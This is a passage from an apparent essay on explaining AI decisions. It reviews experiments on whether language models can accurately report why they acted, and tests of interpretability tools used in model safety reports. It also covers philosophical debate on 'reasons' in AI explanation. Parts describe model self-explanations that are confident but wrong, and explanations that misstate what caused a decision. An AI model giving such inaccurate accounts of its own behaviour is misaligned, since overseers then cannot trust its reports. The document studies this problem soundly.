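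In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept "bread" into the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Sarkar's argument, because the later explanation depended on an earlier internal state. But the explanation was false, since Lindsey had inserted the word, so a report can be wrong even when it depends on the right internal state.

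The experiments don't show that models can name the reasons for an ordinary decision. An injected concept is unrelated to the conversation, while an applicant's debt is one of many details in her application that might have affected the decision. The models may also have invented much of what they added, such as a description of the injected thought as "overly intense". Lindsey didn't train the models for the experiments, so learning to explain couldn't have changed them.

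*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* reports a less encouraging experiment with three smaller open models. The researchers used a similar kind of injection to make each model answer questions in a joyful, angry, fearful or calm state. Then, with nothing injected, they asked the model to predict how it would answer in one of those states, sometimes including example answers from a different one. The score is negative if the prediction shared more words with the real answers from the named state, and positive if it shared more with those from the wrong state.

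| | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four examples from the wrong state | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Wrong-state examples, correctly labelled | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Wrong-state examples, falsely labelled as the named state | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

The wrong examples pulled all three models' predictions towards the wrong state. The effect was small compared with the scores of real answers from the named state, which were between −0.75 and −0.96. The last two rows come from a version with a different answer format, so they are best compared with each other. A false label moved Gemma's prediction much further towards the wrong state than a correct label did.

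The experiment shows that examples in a prompt can change a self-report, but it is a weak test of introspection because the models weren't in any of the emotional states when they made their predictions.

### Training a copy to explain the original

Training might teach models to describe themselves, if they don't normally learn to. Li and colleagues used standard interpretability experiments to find facts about a target model, trained an explainer model to state those facts, and tested it on new ones. They wanted to know whether a copy of the target would explain it better than a different model would.

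Training changes only the explainer's weights, so it can't affect the target's behaviour. But the trained explainer is no longer the model it describes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strict sense. It is close to an ordinary post-hoc explanation, with a primary model and a separate explanation model that started from the same weights.

In the main task, the explainer received a pattern of activations from the target, Llama 3.1 8B, and described the kind of text that produces it, such as city names. Another model then used the description to predict how strongly the pattern would appear in different texts. On activations from ordinary web pages, the correlation between these predictions and the real values was 0.50 when the explainer was a copy of the target, 0.21 when it was Qwen3 8B, and at most 0.34 when it was the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

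The copy also needed less training data. With 0.8% of the data, it reached 71% of its final score on a related test, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score. However, the slightly older Llama 3 8B described the target about as well as the copy did, with a correlation of 0.49. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar internal representations, which a closely related model can share.

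In the second task, the researchers replaced some of the target's activations with those from another prompt. For example, they might insert activations from a sentence about Rome while the target completed "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the output would change and, if so, to what. When the target was Qwen, Qwen's copy was exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama's copy. When the target was Llama, Llama's copy was right 48.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for Qwen's copy.

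These scores fell only to 59.9% and 45.2% when the copies no longer received the replacement activations. Even without the activations, both copies did better than the other model did with them. Most of the copies' success must have come from something other than reading those activations.

The third task used multiple-choice questions with hints. The explainer had to say whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and what the new answer would be. "Exactly right" means the explainer got both parts right, and the yes-or-no score is an F1 score for the first part alone.

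| Target | Explainer | Exactly right | Yes-or-no score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 62.7% | 73.4 |
| Qwen | Llama | 14.6% | 52.4 |
| Llama | Llama | 18.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama | Qwen | 33.1% | 59.4 |

Li and colleagues originally hypothesized that a model explains itself better than another model can. But Qwen was exactly right about Llama nearly twice as often as Llama was about itself. Still, each explainer did better on itself than on the other model, which the researchers describe as a different kind of privileged access.

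### Finding causes by experiment

Hint tests are convenient because the researchers know in advance what might have caused the answer. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to study behaviour whose causes nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), uses language models to run experiments on another model:

1. It runs the model being studied on thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
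2. An investigator model looks for an unexpected behaviour in the responses.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge checks how well the results support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigator renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had misled the model, because the function doesn't treat its inputs as a maximum and a minimum.

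Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results, so they don't have to assume that the investigator's written explanations are right. They turn each edit into a claim that it would change the behaviour, and count the claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15.

They first used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled components. A predictor model read the conversation and judged how likely each claim was to be true, either with one of the tools or without any. The score is the chance that it rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gets 0.5. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

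| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools often described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were usually already in the conversation. The predictor needed the link between them, which the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated for only 3 of the 479 true claims the researchers examined.

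The descriptions were sometimes misleading. Gemma once filled in a streamer's name, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

All three tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide something and then looked for it. Such hidden content can stand out because it isn't in the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt.

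Anthropic uses tools like these in the safety reports it publishes with new models, for instance to support a statement that a model regarded some action as legitimate. In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a statement is reassuring only if the model would have acted differently had it not regarded the action as legitimate, which is a causal claim. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence" for now. They still consider the tools useful for detecting states that nothing else can reveal. They also note that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simpler than those in the safety reports.

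The test also let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict. Reading activations does not affect the model's behaviour.

### Training on the results

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to judge claims about themselves. After responding to a prompt, the model was shown a proposed edit to that prompt and had to say, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3 8B on 36,824 such examples.

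The training also improved Qwen's predictions about the effect of hints, which the researchers hadn't targeted. Before training, Qwen almost always predicted that removing the hint would change its answer, so it was right about half the time. After training, its accuracy, calculated from the reported error rates, was about 87% when the hint was a user's opinion on a moral dispute and 65% on multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the same conversations, reached about 78% and 83%, respectively.

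Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the results of edits, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled stronger models. Other researchers have started to use CHIVE for similar purposes. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), for example, describes running it on a newer model, Qwen3.6 27B, to produce training data. The paper used two sets of 2,000 prompts.

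Here, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments, the model that learns to explain could also be the one people keep using. The training can therefore change the behaviour it is meant to explain, while the correct answers still describe the original model. Karvonen and colleagues report that the ordinary version of the training weakened Qwen's ability to reason before answering.

They also tried a version with a penalty for changing next-token probabilities in ordinary conversations. The penalty kept Qwen's behaviour almost the same, changing it about as little as storing the weights less precisely does. Qwen's predictions about itself were no better than without the penalty, so the earlier shift in behaviour doesn't seem to have made them less accurate. But this version shows that a model can learn to answer questions about itself with very little effect on its other behaviour.

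### Why two tests of privileged access disagree

To look for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then tested both on new claims about Qwen. They did the same with claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Li and colleagues had used the same two models for their hint task and reported that models had an advantage in explaining themselves.

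Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. Privileged access may be fragile, and they cite an earlier study by Binder and colleagues that used a different pair of models and found no privileged access with hints. Alternatively, a model may have to learn its general habits from the training data before it can benefit from any inside information. CHIVE's claims are so varied that perhaps neither model got past that first stage.

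Li and colleagues' own results suggest that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. CHIVE uses only a yes-or-no question, and on the yes-or-no part of the hint task, Qwen and Llama did about equally well at explaining Llama. Qwen did much better than Llama at explaining Qwen, but this may be partly because Llama had barely learned the task. Even when explaining itself, Llama named the new answer about as often as random guessing among four options would.

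This doesn't fully explain the results, because each model did better on itself than on the other. A likely reason is that a copy of a model can answer the question itself. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would say without the hint by ignoring the hint and giving its own answer, which will usually match. Someone might likewise predict her identical twin's choice by asking herself what she would choose, without knowing the twin's reasons.

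That shortcut would help less with CHIVE, where the model has to judge in one word how an edit would affect how often some behaviour occurs across many long responses. A direct test would compare questions that a model can answer by trying them on itself with questions that it can't, using the same models and amount of training.

### Explanations that follow a changing model

If training changes a model's behaviour, explanations based on the old behaviour should become less accurate. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this doesn't always happen. They trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt, such as a hint. The correct explanations came from the original model, $M_0$, and stayed fixed. A second term in the loss kept the behaviour of the model in training, $M$, close to the original's:

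$$L=\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_M(e\mid q)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{M_0}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The first term penalises the model for giving low probability to the correct explanation $e$ of a question $q$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how far the model's probabilities for an answer $y$ to an ordinary prompt $x$ have moved from the original model's.

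Training the model to explain its behaviour still changed that behaviour, though the second term made the change smaller. In one set of hint experiments, the trained model gave the same answers as the original, both with and without the hint, on about 80% of questions.

Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it. According to the fixed explanation, removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model now answers B either way, that explanation is out of date. Guo and colleagues examined cases like this, where the old and new behaviour required different explanations. The trained model's explanation fit its new behaviour better than its old behaviour in 79% of cases involving hints, 82% involving moral judgements and 63% involving refusals of requests. They call this introspective coupling.

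The explanations may be accurate because the models' behaviour changed to match them, as happened when the lender moved its scores towards its own description. Two of Guo and colleagues' experiments are evidence against this possibility.

In one experiment, they replaced some or all of the correct explanations with ones that described Llama, which matched Qwen's own only 53% of the time. Training on these didn't make Qwen behave more like Llama. Qwen's explanations still fitted its current behaviour better than they fitted the original Qwen's or Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69% when all the training explanations described Llama.

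In the other experiment, the researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to real ones, but never showed it an explanation for a nonsense question. Afterwards, it correctly explained its behaviour on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones. A model without the nonsense training did no better than chance at explaining this behaviour. The researchers had chosen the new behaviour themselves, so the explanations must have reflected it.

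They also intervened on the internal state, as the argument about self-reports requires, by copying activations from one question to another and measuring the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Copying that changed one tended to change the other, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the second term. That model's behaviour had drifted further from the original model's, and its explanations fitted the original better than they fitted the model that gave them.

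Guo and colleagues think that coupling depends on how well the training explanations match the model's current behaviour. When they directly controlled the share of explanations that matched, coupling appeared at 70% or more and disappeared at 60% or less. But they found evidence against this account in an experiment with different learning rates, and they describe the account as incomplete.

The twin shortcut could also explain coupling. If the model predicts what it would answer without the hint by working out that answer afresh, its explanations will change whenever its behaviour does. Developers could then ask a model about unintended effects of later training without collecting new explanations each time. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues added training on empathetic conversations, which makes models more likely to agree with users, and the model's explanations shifted along with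 its answers.

However, each of their models learned about only one kind of cue, and the question always named the part of the prompt to remove. A user who asks why a model refused a loan usually doesn't know which part of the application to ask about.

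## How giving reasons affects people, and whether it could affect machines

People also explain their decisions after making them, and they are often wrong about what caused them. Several philosophers conclude that we shouldn't hold machines to a higher standard. One reply is that a person who gives a reason tends to act on it afterwards, even if it was false when she gave it, while explaining a classifier with LIME doesn't change how the classifier behaves.

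### The equal opacity argument

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls the case for treating people and machines alike the "equal opacity argument". Psychologists have found that people often can't identify the causes of their own decisions and offer sensible-sounding reasons instead. We usually accept those reasons, even from judges and doctors. On this argument, it would therefore be a double standard to reject a machine's simplified explanation for not being a full and accurate causal account.

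John Zerilli and three co-authors wrote in 2019 that people are "frequently mistaken" about their real motives and good at inventing rationalizations. Cameron Buckner concluded that an unbiased assessment would rate people and deep neural networks as about equally transparent. Alex John London makes a similar argument about medicine, reported in Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026). London points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work, so a hospital that insists on explainable systems may harm its patients if those systems are less accurate.

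Peters thinks the argument goes too far, because evidence that people are often wrong about their reasons doesn't show that their decisions are never more transparent than a machine's. He claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, which could be true even if machines are more transparent overall.

### Zerilli's intentional explanations

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends simplified explanations in more detail. He starts from how people normally explain their actions, by citing beliefs and desires. For example, a judge might explain a light sentence by saying that she believed the offender was sorry and that she wanted to help him reform. Zerilli calls this an intentional explanation.

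He applies the idea to machines through the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires if that helps predict what it will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves by calculating the flow of electrons through its circuits or working through its code, but it is much easier to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win. Nothing inside the computer has to resemble a belief for this to work.

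Zerilli argues that a brief explanation that predicts a system's behaviour well is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified. Suppose a town council bans tall buildings. Residents could judge the ban from a statement that most members wanted to protect the local recreation areas, but not from brain scans of every member during the vote, even though the scans would contain far more detail.

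As a machine example, he imagines a network that assesses prisoners for parole. It has learned to give a high risk score when the offence is above 8 on a ten-point scale and the prisoner is over 21, and a low score otherwise. Anyone who knows these "beliefs" can predict that an 18-year-old with a level-7 offence will get a low score. He also uses the wolf classifier as an example. Once LIME has shown that the classifier treats snow as a sign of a wolf, anyone who knows about wolves can see that this is a bad reason.

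Zerilli suggests that the predictions need only be as good as the ones we can make from people's explanations of their own decisions. He admits that it may be impossible to measure how good those are. But he sees no basis for thinking that a classifier would do worse, since it has no hidden motives and is probably less complex than a brain. Peters knew of no study that had compared the two.

Good predictions are weaker evidence for an explanation than Zerilli assumes. He says that they serve to verify it, but the postcode rule correctly predicted 900 of 1,000 decisions by a lender that used only income. Zerilli discusses a similar case, in which a parole model uses age and criminal history, both correlated with race, and an explanation cites race. He thinks this explanation would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores, because it would pick up a real correlation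 that discrimination may have helped to produce. That makes it useful to someone studying how the model treats different groups, but it wouldn't tell a prisoner what counted against him, because changing the race on his form would leave his score the same.

Zerilli accepts that some situations call for a deeper explanation, such as a malfunction or a correlation that nobody understands. For example, a system might find that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. This is probably because doctors treat them more aggressively, but an explanation that cited only asthma wouldn't reveal that.

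### Choice blindness

Some of Buckner's evidence comes from "choice blindness" experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues. In one that Peters describes, an experimenter asked participants to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces. Shortly afterwards, the experimenter used sleight of hand to show them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants didn't notice the swap, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

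If a participant praised the smile of the person in the second photograph, that smile can't be the reason for her choice, because she had chosen the other photograph. Buckner infers that people have no direct access to the causes of their decisions and have to work them out indirectly, much as an explanation algorithm does.

Peters replies that the experiment shows what people fail to notice, but not how they behave afterwards. In a follow-up study, Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose between the same faces again. Those who had experienced a swap kept picking the face they had given reasons for rather than the one they had first chosen.

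In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues found something similar with political attitudes. They asked people to rate a policy statement, then falsely told some of them that their positive rating applied to the opposite claim. Many didn't notice and defended a view they hadn't expressed. The change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for it. Peters takes this as a sign that giving reasons strengthened the new attitude.

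In these studies, people's later choices came to match a false description of an earlier one. But the follow-up with faces is weaker evidence for Peters's main claim, which is about reasons. A participant who cited a smile and then picked the same face again may have remembered it as her choice. To find out whether smiles now guide her choices, an experimenter would have to show her new pairs in which only one person is smiling.

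### How a stated reason can become a real one

Philosophers have mostly treated self-knowledge as a kind of detection. On some accounts, people look inward and find a belief or desire. On others, they infer it from their own behaviour, as they would for anyone else. Peters draws on the "mindshaping" tradition, which includes Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki. On this view, someone who says "I believe the bridge is safe" also takes on a role. Other people now expect her to say yes if asked whether the bridge is safe and to be willing to cross it, and they may criticise her if she refuses. She therefore has an incentive to make her behaviour fit her words. A regulative reason is a stated reason that affects the speaker in this way.

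Peters gives the example of a recruiter who turns down an applicant and cites a lack of work experience. If she soon makes a conflicting decision without any new evidence, her colleagues will probably call her inconsistent rather than just conclude that experience matters to her only on some days. Peters argues that this criticism would be hard to explain if giving a reason involved no commitment. He adds that such criticism is fairly uncommon, which suggests that people mostly act consistently with the reasons they give.

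However, criticism may be uncommon because few people see enough decisions to notice an inconsistency. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, imagine a racist judge who gives Black defendants harsh sentences, citing their lack of remorse, but never counts lack of remorse against white defendants. Each punishment looks justified on its own, and only someone who compares cases by race will find the problem. Peters does say the pressure to be consistent is strongest where colleagues check each other's decisions, as in medicine and the courts.

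Acting consistently with a stated reason may also leave the real one in place. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but doesn't realise this and tells her that the problem was her debt. To be consistent, the officer now has to count high debt against other applicants, but can still refuse people with low debt because of their postcodes. Peters acknowledges that a commitment can't change the cause of the original decision, and that its effect can combine with that cause as well as work against it. The officer's explanation becomes more accurate, since debt now affects decisions, but it still omits the postcode.

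### Why an explanation model does not regulate a classifier

Peters illustrates how machines differ from people with a classifier that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, in a population where ethnicity correlates with age. An explanation model wrongly reports that the classifier uses age. Because the explanation model has no effect on the classifier, this error will persist for every later prisoner unless a person finds and corrects it. A human official who gave age as the reason would feel at least some pressure to start using age.

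Peters thinks there is a good reason for this lack of feedback, which is that people use black boxes because their complexity makes them accurate. If the explanation model determined which factors the classifier could use, it would make the classifier less accurate and also redundant, as a perfect explanation would in Rudin's argument.

Feedback from explanations doesn't have to make a classifier redundant or less accurate, because most stated reasons don't fix the whole decision. For example, an instruction to ignore the postcode doesn't determine who gets a loan. The training penalties of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez also left much of the decision open, and the improved versions from Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla usually raised average accuracy. LIME and SHAP don't provide this feedback on their own.

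Regulation also matters less when the explanation is right. If a lender's model refuses people because of their debts, and nobody retrains it, no commitment is needed for it to treat the next applicant the same way. In this respect a fixed model is more dependable than a person. Peters's contrast matters most when the explanation is wrong at first, because a person may then change to fit it and a fixed model won't.

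Peters considers the objection that machines' explanations might be more accurate anyway, for the reasons Zerilli gives. He replies that mindshaping helps make people predictable despite their complexity and motives to deceive, and that nobody has tested whether people's or machines' explanations better predict their behavior. He concedes that weakness of will sometimes stops people from acting on the reasons they state.

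Another objection is that many expert decisions are intuitive, so the expert can't give a reason for them. Peters answers that such intuitions often begin as conscious reasoning. A medical student learns why a symptom matters, practises until she responds to it automatically, and may eventually forget the explanation. Her judgement is opaque, but it has a better origin than a correlation that a network found unaided. Peters admits that training can also instil prejudices this way.

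People trust a doctor's reasons partly because they assume the doctor will stick to them. Peters warns that they may wrongly give the same trust to a program that produces the same kind of sentence. He wants institutions to tell people that the explanation does not constrain the system, but he recognises that this could make them distrust a system that is usually right.

### Motivating and normative reasons

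The word "reason" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A motivating reason is the consideration that led someone to act. A normative reason is one that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acted on it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who suspects that he has caught a disease carried in the blood. He donates blood, and his motivating reason is that the donation service will test it and tell him the result. But donating puts patients at risk, and he could have asked his doctor for a test instead, so the normative reasons are, on balance, against donating.

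Babic and Cohen use this distinction to sharpen the rationalization objection. They argue that people who ask for an explanation want the motivating reason, but that LIME and SHAP provide something else labeled an explanation. They call these algorithms "insincere-by-design", but clarify that they don't mean an algorithm chooses to deceive.

Their main illustration is a clerk at a parole hearing. A prisoner asks why the judge refused him, and the clerk looks through that morning's decisions for a pattern. Everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and this prisoner hadn't, so the clerk gives that as the reason. But everyone who got parole might also have been wearing a blue T-shirt. The clerk has no evidence that the judge cared about either, and the prisoner may spend months working for a diploma that makes no difference to his chances of parole.

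The clerk is a good analogy for the postcode rule but not for LIME, which runs the model again on altered inputs. A clerk who worked like LIME could repeat the hearing with the prisoner in a different shirt, and would soon find out that the shirt was irrelevant.

Babic and Cohen also object that LIME gives different applicants different explanations. They describe an imaginary law school whose network admits students based on their grades and entrance exam scores. A straight line that matches the network well for average applicants suggests that someone with an exam score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires about 3.4. LIME would fit a new line for that applicant, but then two rejected applicants who compared their explanations could find that neither line accounted for both decisions.

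The school can still be sincere in giving both lines, since a hill can have different slopes in different places. It would mislead its applicants if it presented either line as its admission rule, or didn't say how far from each applicant the line was accurate.

Some legal scholars place less weight on the reasons that actually motivated a decision. Gillian Hadfield argues that a bank only has to give legitimate reasons that are consistent with the facts, such as a low credit score, even if they aren't what produced the decision. Mathilde Cohen argues that judges rarely have to state the reasons that actually moved them.

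Babic and Cohen reply with an example of two pilots flying one behind the other. The pilot in front slows down because of thick cloud, but says it was because the gap between the planes had grown too large. Either would have been a good reason. The pilot behind believes him, so he doesn't slow down at the next thick cloud and may crash into him. Anyone who has to plan around a decision-maker, such as a loan applicant who wants to do better next time, needs to know the reason that motivated the decision.

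Babic and Cohen accept that judges often can't tell what really moved them, and that appeal courts therefore assess the reasons in the written judgment. They think this is accepted because the law can't require the impossible. But a lender can use an interpretable model and report exactly what produced a score. So even if people are as opaque as neural networks, that doesn't excuse a lender who could have chosen an interpretable model. This reply to the equal opacity argument doesn't depend on people living up to their reasons. It doesn't apply where no interpretable model works well enough, and Babic and Cohen agree that such cases exist.

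### Whether a classifier can have reasons

Some philosophers think that a classifier can have motivating reasons of its own. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical personnel manager, Herbert, who likes an applicant called April. His company's software leaves her out of its top three. If Herbert doesn't know why, he can only guess whether to trust the software or himself, which makes it hard to hold him responsible for the result.

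If Herbert knew the reasons for the software's output, he could find the source of the disagreement. It might be a fact he can check, such as how much work experience April has. Or he and the software might be using the same facts differently. For instance, the software might have picked up a pattern that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs.

Baum and colleagues define a motivating reason as information that plays a certain role in producing the output, whether or not the system is aware of it. They think LIME can help find such reasons, as it did with the snow. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, also argues that it can be appropriate to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. The argument begins with the observation that people rely on these systems because they perform well.

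Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects this view and names both Zerilli and Baum and colleagues as his targets. He considers two families of theories about what it is to explain an action by a reason:

- On causal or dispositional theories, the reason has to involve a normative attitude, such as taking something to count in favour of the action. Graff argues that it is unclear how the internal states of a black box could amount to such an attitude.
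- On interpretative theories, the explanation has to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives it must be able to answer further questions about why the decision seemed right, and the decision-maker must have recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff argues that black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions.

He prefers to call the results causal explanations and warns that talking about reasons could lead users to expect too much of a system and rely on it too heavily.

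Part of this dispute is about definitions, because Baum and colleagues deliberately leave out the awareness that people normally have of their reasons. Herbert can solve his immediate problem the same way under either definition. "The software ranked April lower because its records show only two years of experience" is a causal statement, and he can use it to decide what to check. Calling it a "reason" adds the expectation that he can follow up, as he could with a human colleague, by asking why two years isn't enough and holding her to her answer for the next applicant. An attribution from LIME doesn't let him do that, so Graff's warning about false expectations seems justified.

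Calling an inaccurate explanation a reason doesn't make it acceptable. Baum and colleagues require the explanation to refer to information that actually contributed to the output, "and not to confabulations". Zerilli is more lenient and would accept a highly idealized explanation as long as it predicted well.

### Justification in place of explanation

When no interpretable model is good enough, Babic and colleagues propose justification, which means offering normative reasons for a black box's decisions instead of promising motivating ones. They argue that people can trust a model they don't understand, as they trust paracetamol, if it is reliable and someone can justify its results. Understanding a model is also not enough to make people trust it. A simple, readable formula for allocating donor kidneys would lose people's trust if it also marked patients down for driving a red sports car.

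Babic and colleagues describe a kidney queue in which a black box has ranked 50 white patients ahead of 50 Black patients. The white patients are in their fifties and in poor health, while the Black patients are in their twenties and in good health. Tom, one of the Black patients, is 57th. Anyone trying to justify his place would have to consider how much each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long the patient would probably live afterwards, as well as principles such as never taking race into account. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify it, unless perhaps the order had come from a fair lottery. They want people to do this moral reasoning, and are sceptical of automating it.

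Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, partly support this. They point out that people affected by a decision ask why it is right as well as how the system reached it, and that describing the system doesn't show whether the decision is right.

The proposal partly conflicts with Babic and Cohen's earlier reply to Hadfield. A justification won't tell a loan applicant what to change, and the racist judge could justify each of his sentences. The 2026 paper avoids the charge of insincerity because it doesn't present the justification as the cause of the decision. It also considers whether the pattern of results across many people is fair, which would reveal the judge's bias.

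But some of the principles Babic and colleagues mention are about causes. To check that race never counted against Tom, the hospital has to find out whether the model used it, and it can't tell that from whether the queue looks fair. It could change the race in Tom's record and rerun the model, but this wouldn't detect the use of other details that stand in for race. Justifying a decision can therefore require some of the same tests as explaining it.

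People using a reliable model may still make unreliable decisions. Buijsman cites a study in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another study, professional recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. These results count against judging a system by its accuracy alone, but they don't show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman proposes giving AI a supporting role, so that a person can explain the final decision without having to explain the AI. That person could also be subject to the social pressure that Peters describes.

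### Agents whose reasons limit what they can do

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that may be the nearest thing to a regulative reason in a machine. The design adds a set of moral rules to an agent that learns from rewards. In a simple simulated world, the agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, and will drown without help. If the agent moves onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in.

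An agent trained only for speed would ignore all this. The extra rules each link a fact to a kind of action:

- $\delta_1$: if someone is on the bridge, wait.
- $\delta_2$: if someone is drowning, rescue them.

The rules also have an order of priority, here $\delta_1<\delta_2$, so rescuing comes before waiting. At each step, the program works out which rules are binding. A rule is binding if the facts trigger it, its conclusion is compatible with the other binding rules, and no triggered rule of higher priority contradicts it. A filter called a shield then blocks every move that doesn't fit the binding rules.

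| Situation | Triggered rules | Binding rules | Moves the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in danger | none | none | any |
| Someone on the bridge | $\delta_1$ | $\delta_1$ | those that count as waiting |
| Someone drowning | $\delta_2$ | $\delta_2$ | those that begin a rescue |
| Both, and the agent can't do both | $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ | $\delta_2$ | those that begin a rescue |

If the rules had no order of priority, the last case would have two acceptable solutions, and the agent would choose one at random.

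The agent learns its rules from a "moral judge", either a person or another program. When the agent breaks an obligation, the judge tells it what it should have done and why. For example, if the agent pushed someone off the bridge, the judge might say that it should have waited because someone was standing there. The agent then updates its rules, and the shield applies the updated rules from then on.

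These reasons do affect behaviour. If a programmer deleted $\delta_1$, the shield would no longer stop the agent from pushing people off the bridge. The design also avoids Peters's worry about redundancy, because the rules only exclude some moves and the agent still uses what it learned from rewards to choose among the rest. For the same reason, the rules can't fully explain its behaviour, such as why it goes east instead of south when nobody is in danger.

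The judge's corrections play roughly the same role as criticism from colleagues in Peters's account. But stating a reason does not bind the agent to it, because the agent's rules come from the judge and not from its own explanations. Baum and colleagues left testing to future work. They assume that the agent already recognises the morally relevant facts and knows which moves begin a rescue, both of which would be difficult outside a simulation. An agent with a mistaken judge would learn to follow bad reasons as strictly as good ones.

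With a small addition to its program, the agent could add each reason it gives to its rules, which would make it more like the people Peters describes. Suppose it stopped at the bridge because the fastest route had changed, but its explanation was that it had stopped to let someone cross. The new rule would make it stop to let people cross from then on. The explanation would be true of those later stops but still false of the first.

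## Which objections still apply when an agent uses its own explanations

Rudin's objections are about explanations that people read. An agent could also use its explanations itself, and the objections may then apply differently. There are three possible arrangements:

- The agent only reports the explanation to other people and goes on deciding exactly as before.
- The agent consults the explanation, treating it as one input among several in later decisions.
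- The agent conforms to the explanation, so its later decisions have to agree with it.

Peters comes closest to discussing the difference. But he compares people, who often conform to the reasons they give, with explanation systems that he assumes have no effect on the model they explain. His comparison does not cover a machine that consults or conforms to its own explanations.

### A mistaken refusal

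Suppose a lending agent approves people with low debt and refuses everyone else. Anna has a low income and high debt. The agent refuses her and explains that her income was too low. The explanation is false, because the agent would have refused her even if her income had been high. The next applicant, Ben, has a low income but low debt.

If the agent only reports its explanation, it approves Ben. If it consults the explanation when deciding, the result depends on how far Ben's debt score is above the cutoff. Suppose the agent normally scores people's debts from 0 to 1, with higher scores for lower debts, and approves anyone above 0.5. Because of what it said about Anna, it now takes 70% of that score and adds 0.3 if the applicant's income is high, which Ben's is not. A debt score of 0.9 gives him a total of 0.63, so he still gets the loan, but a debt score of 0.6 gives him 0.42, so the agent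 refuses him.

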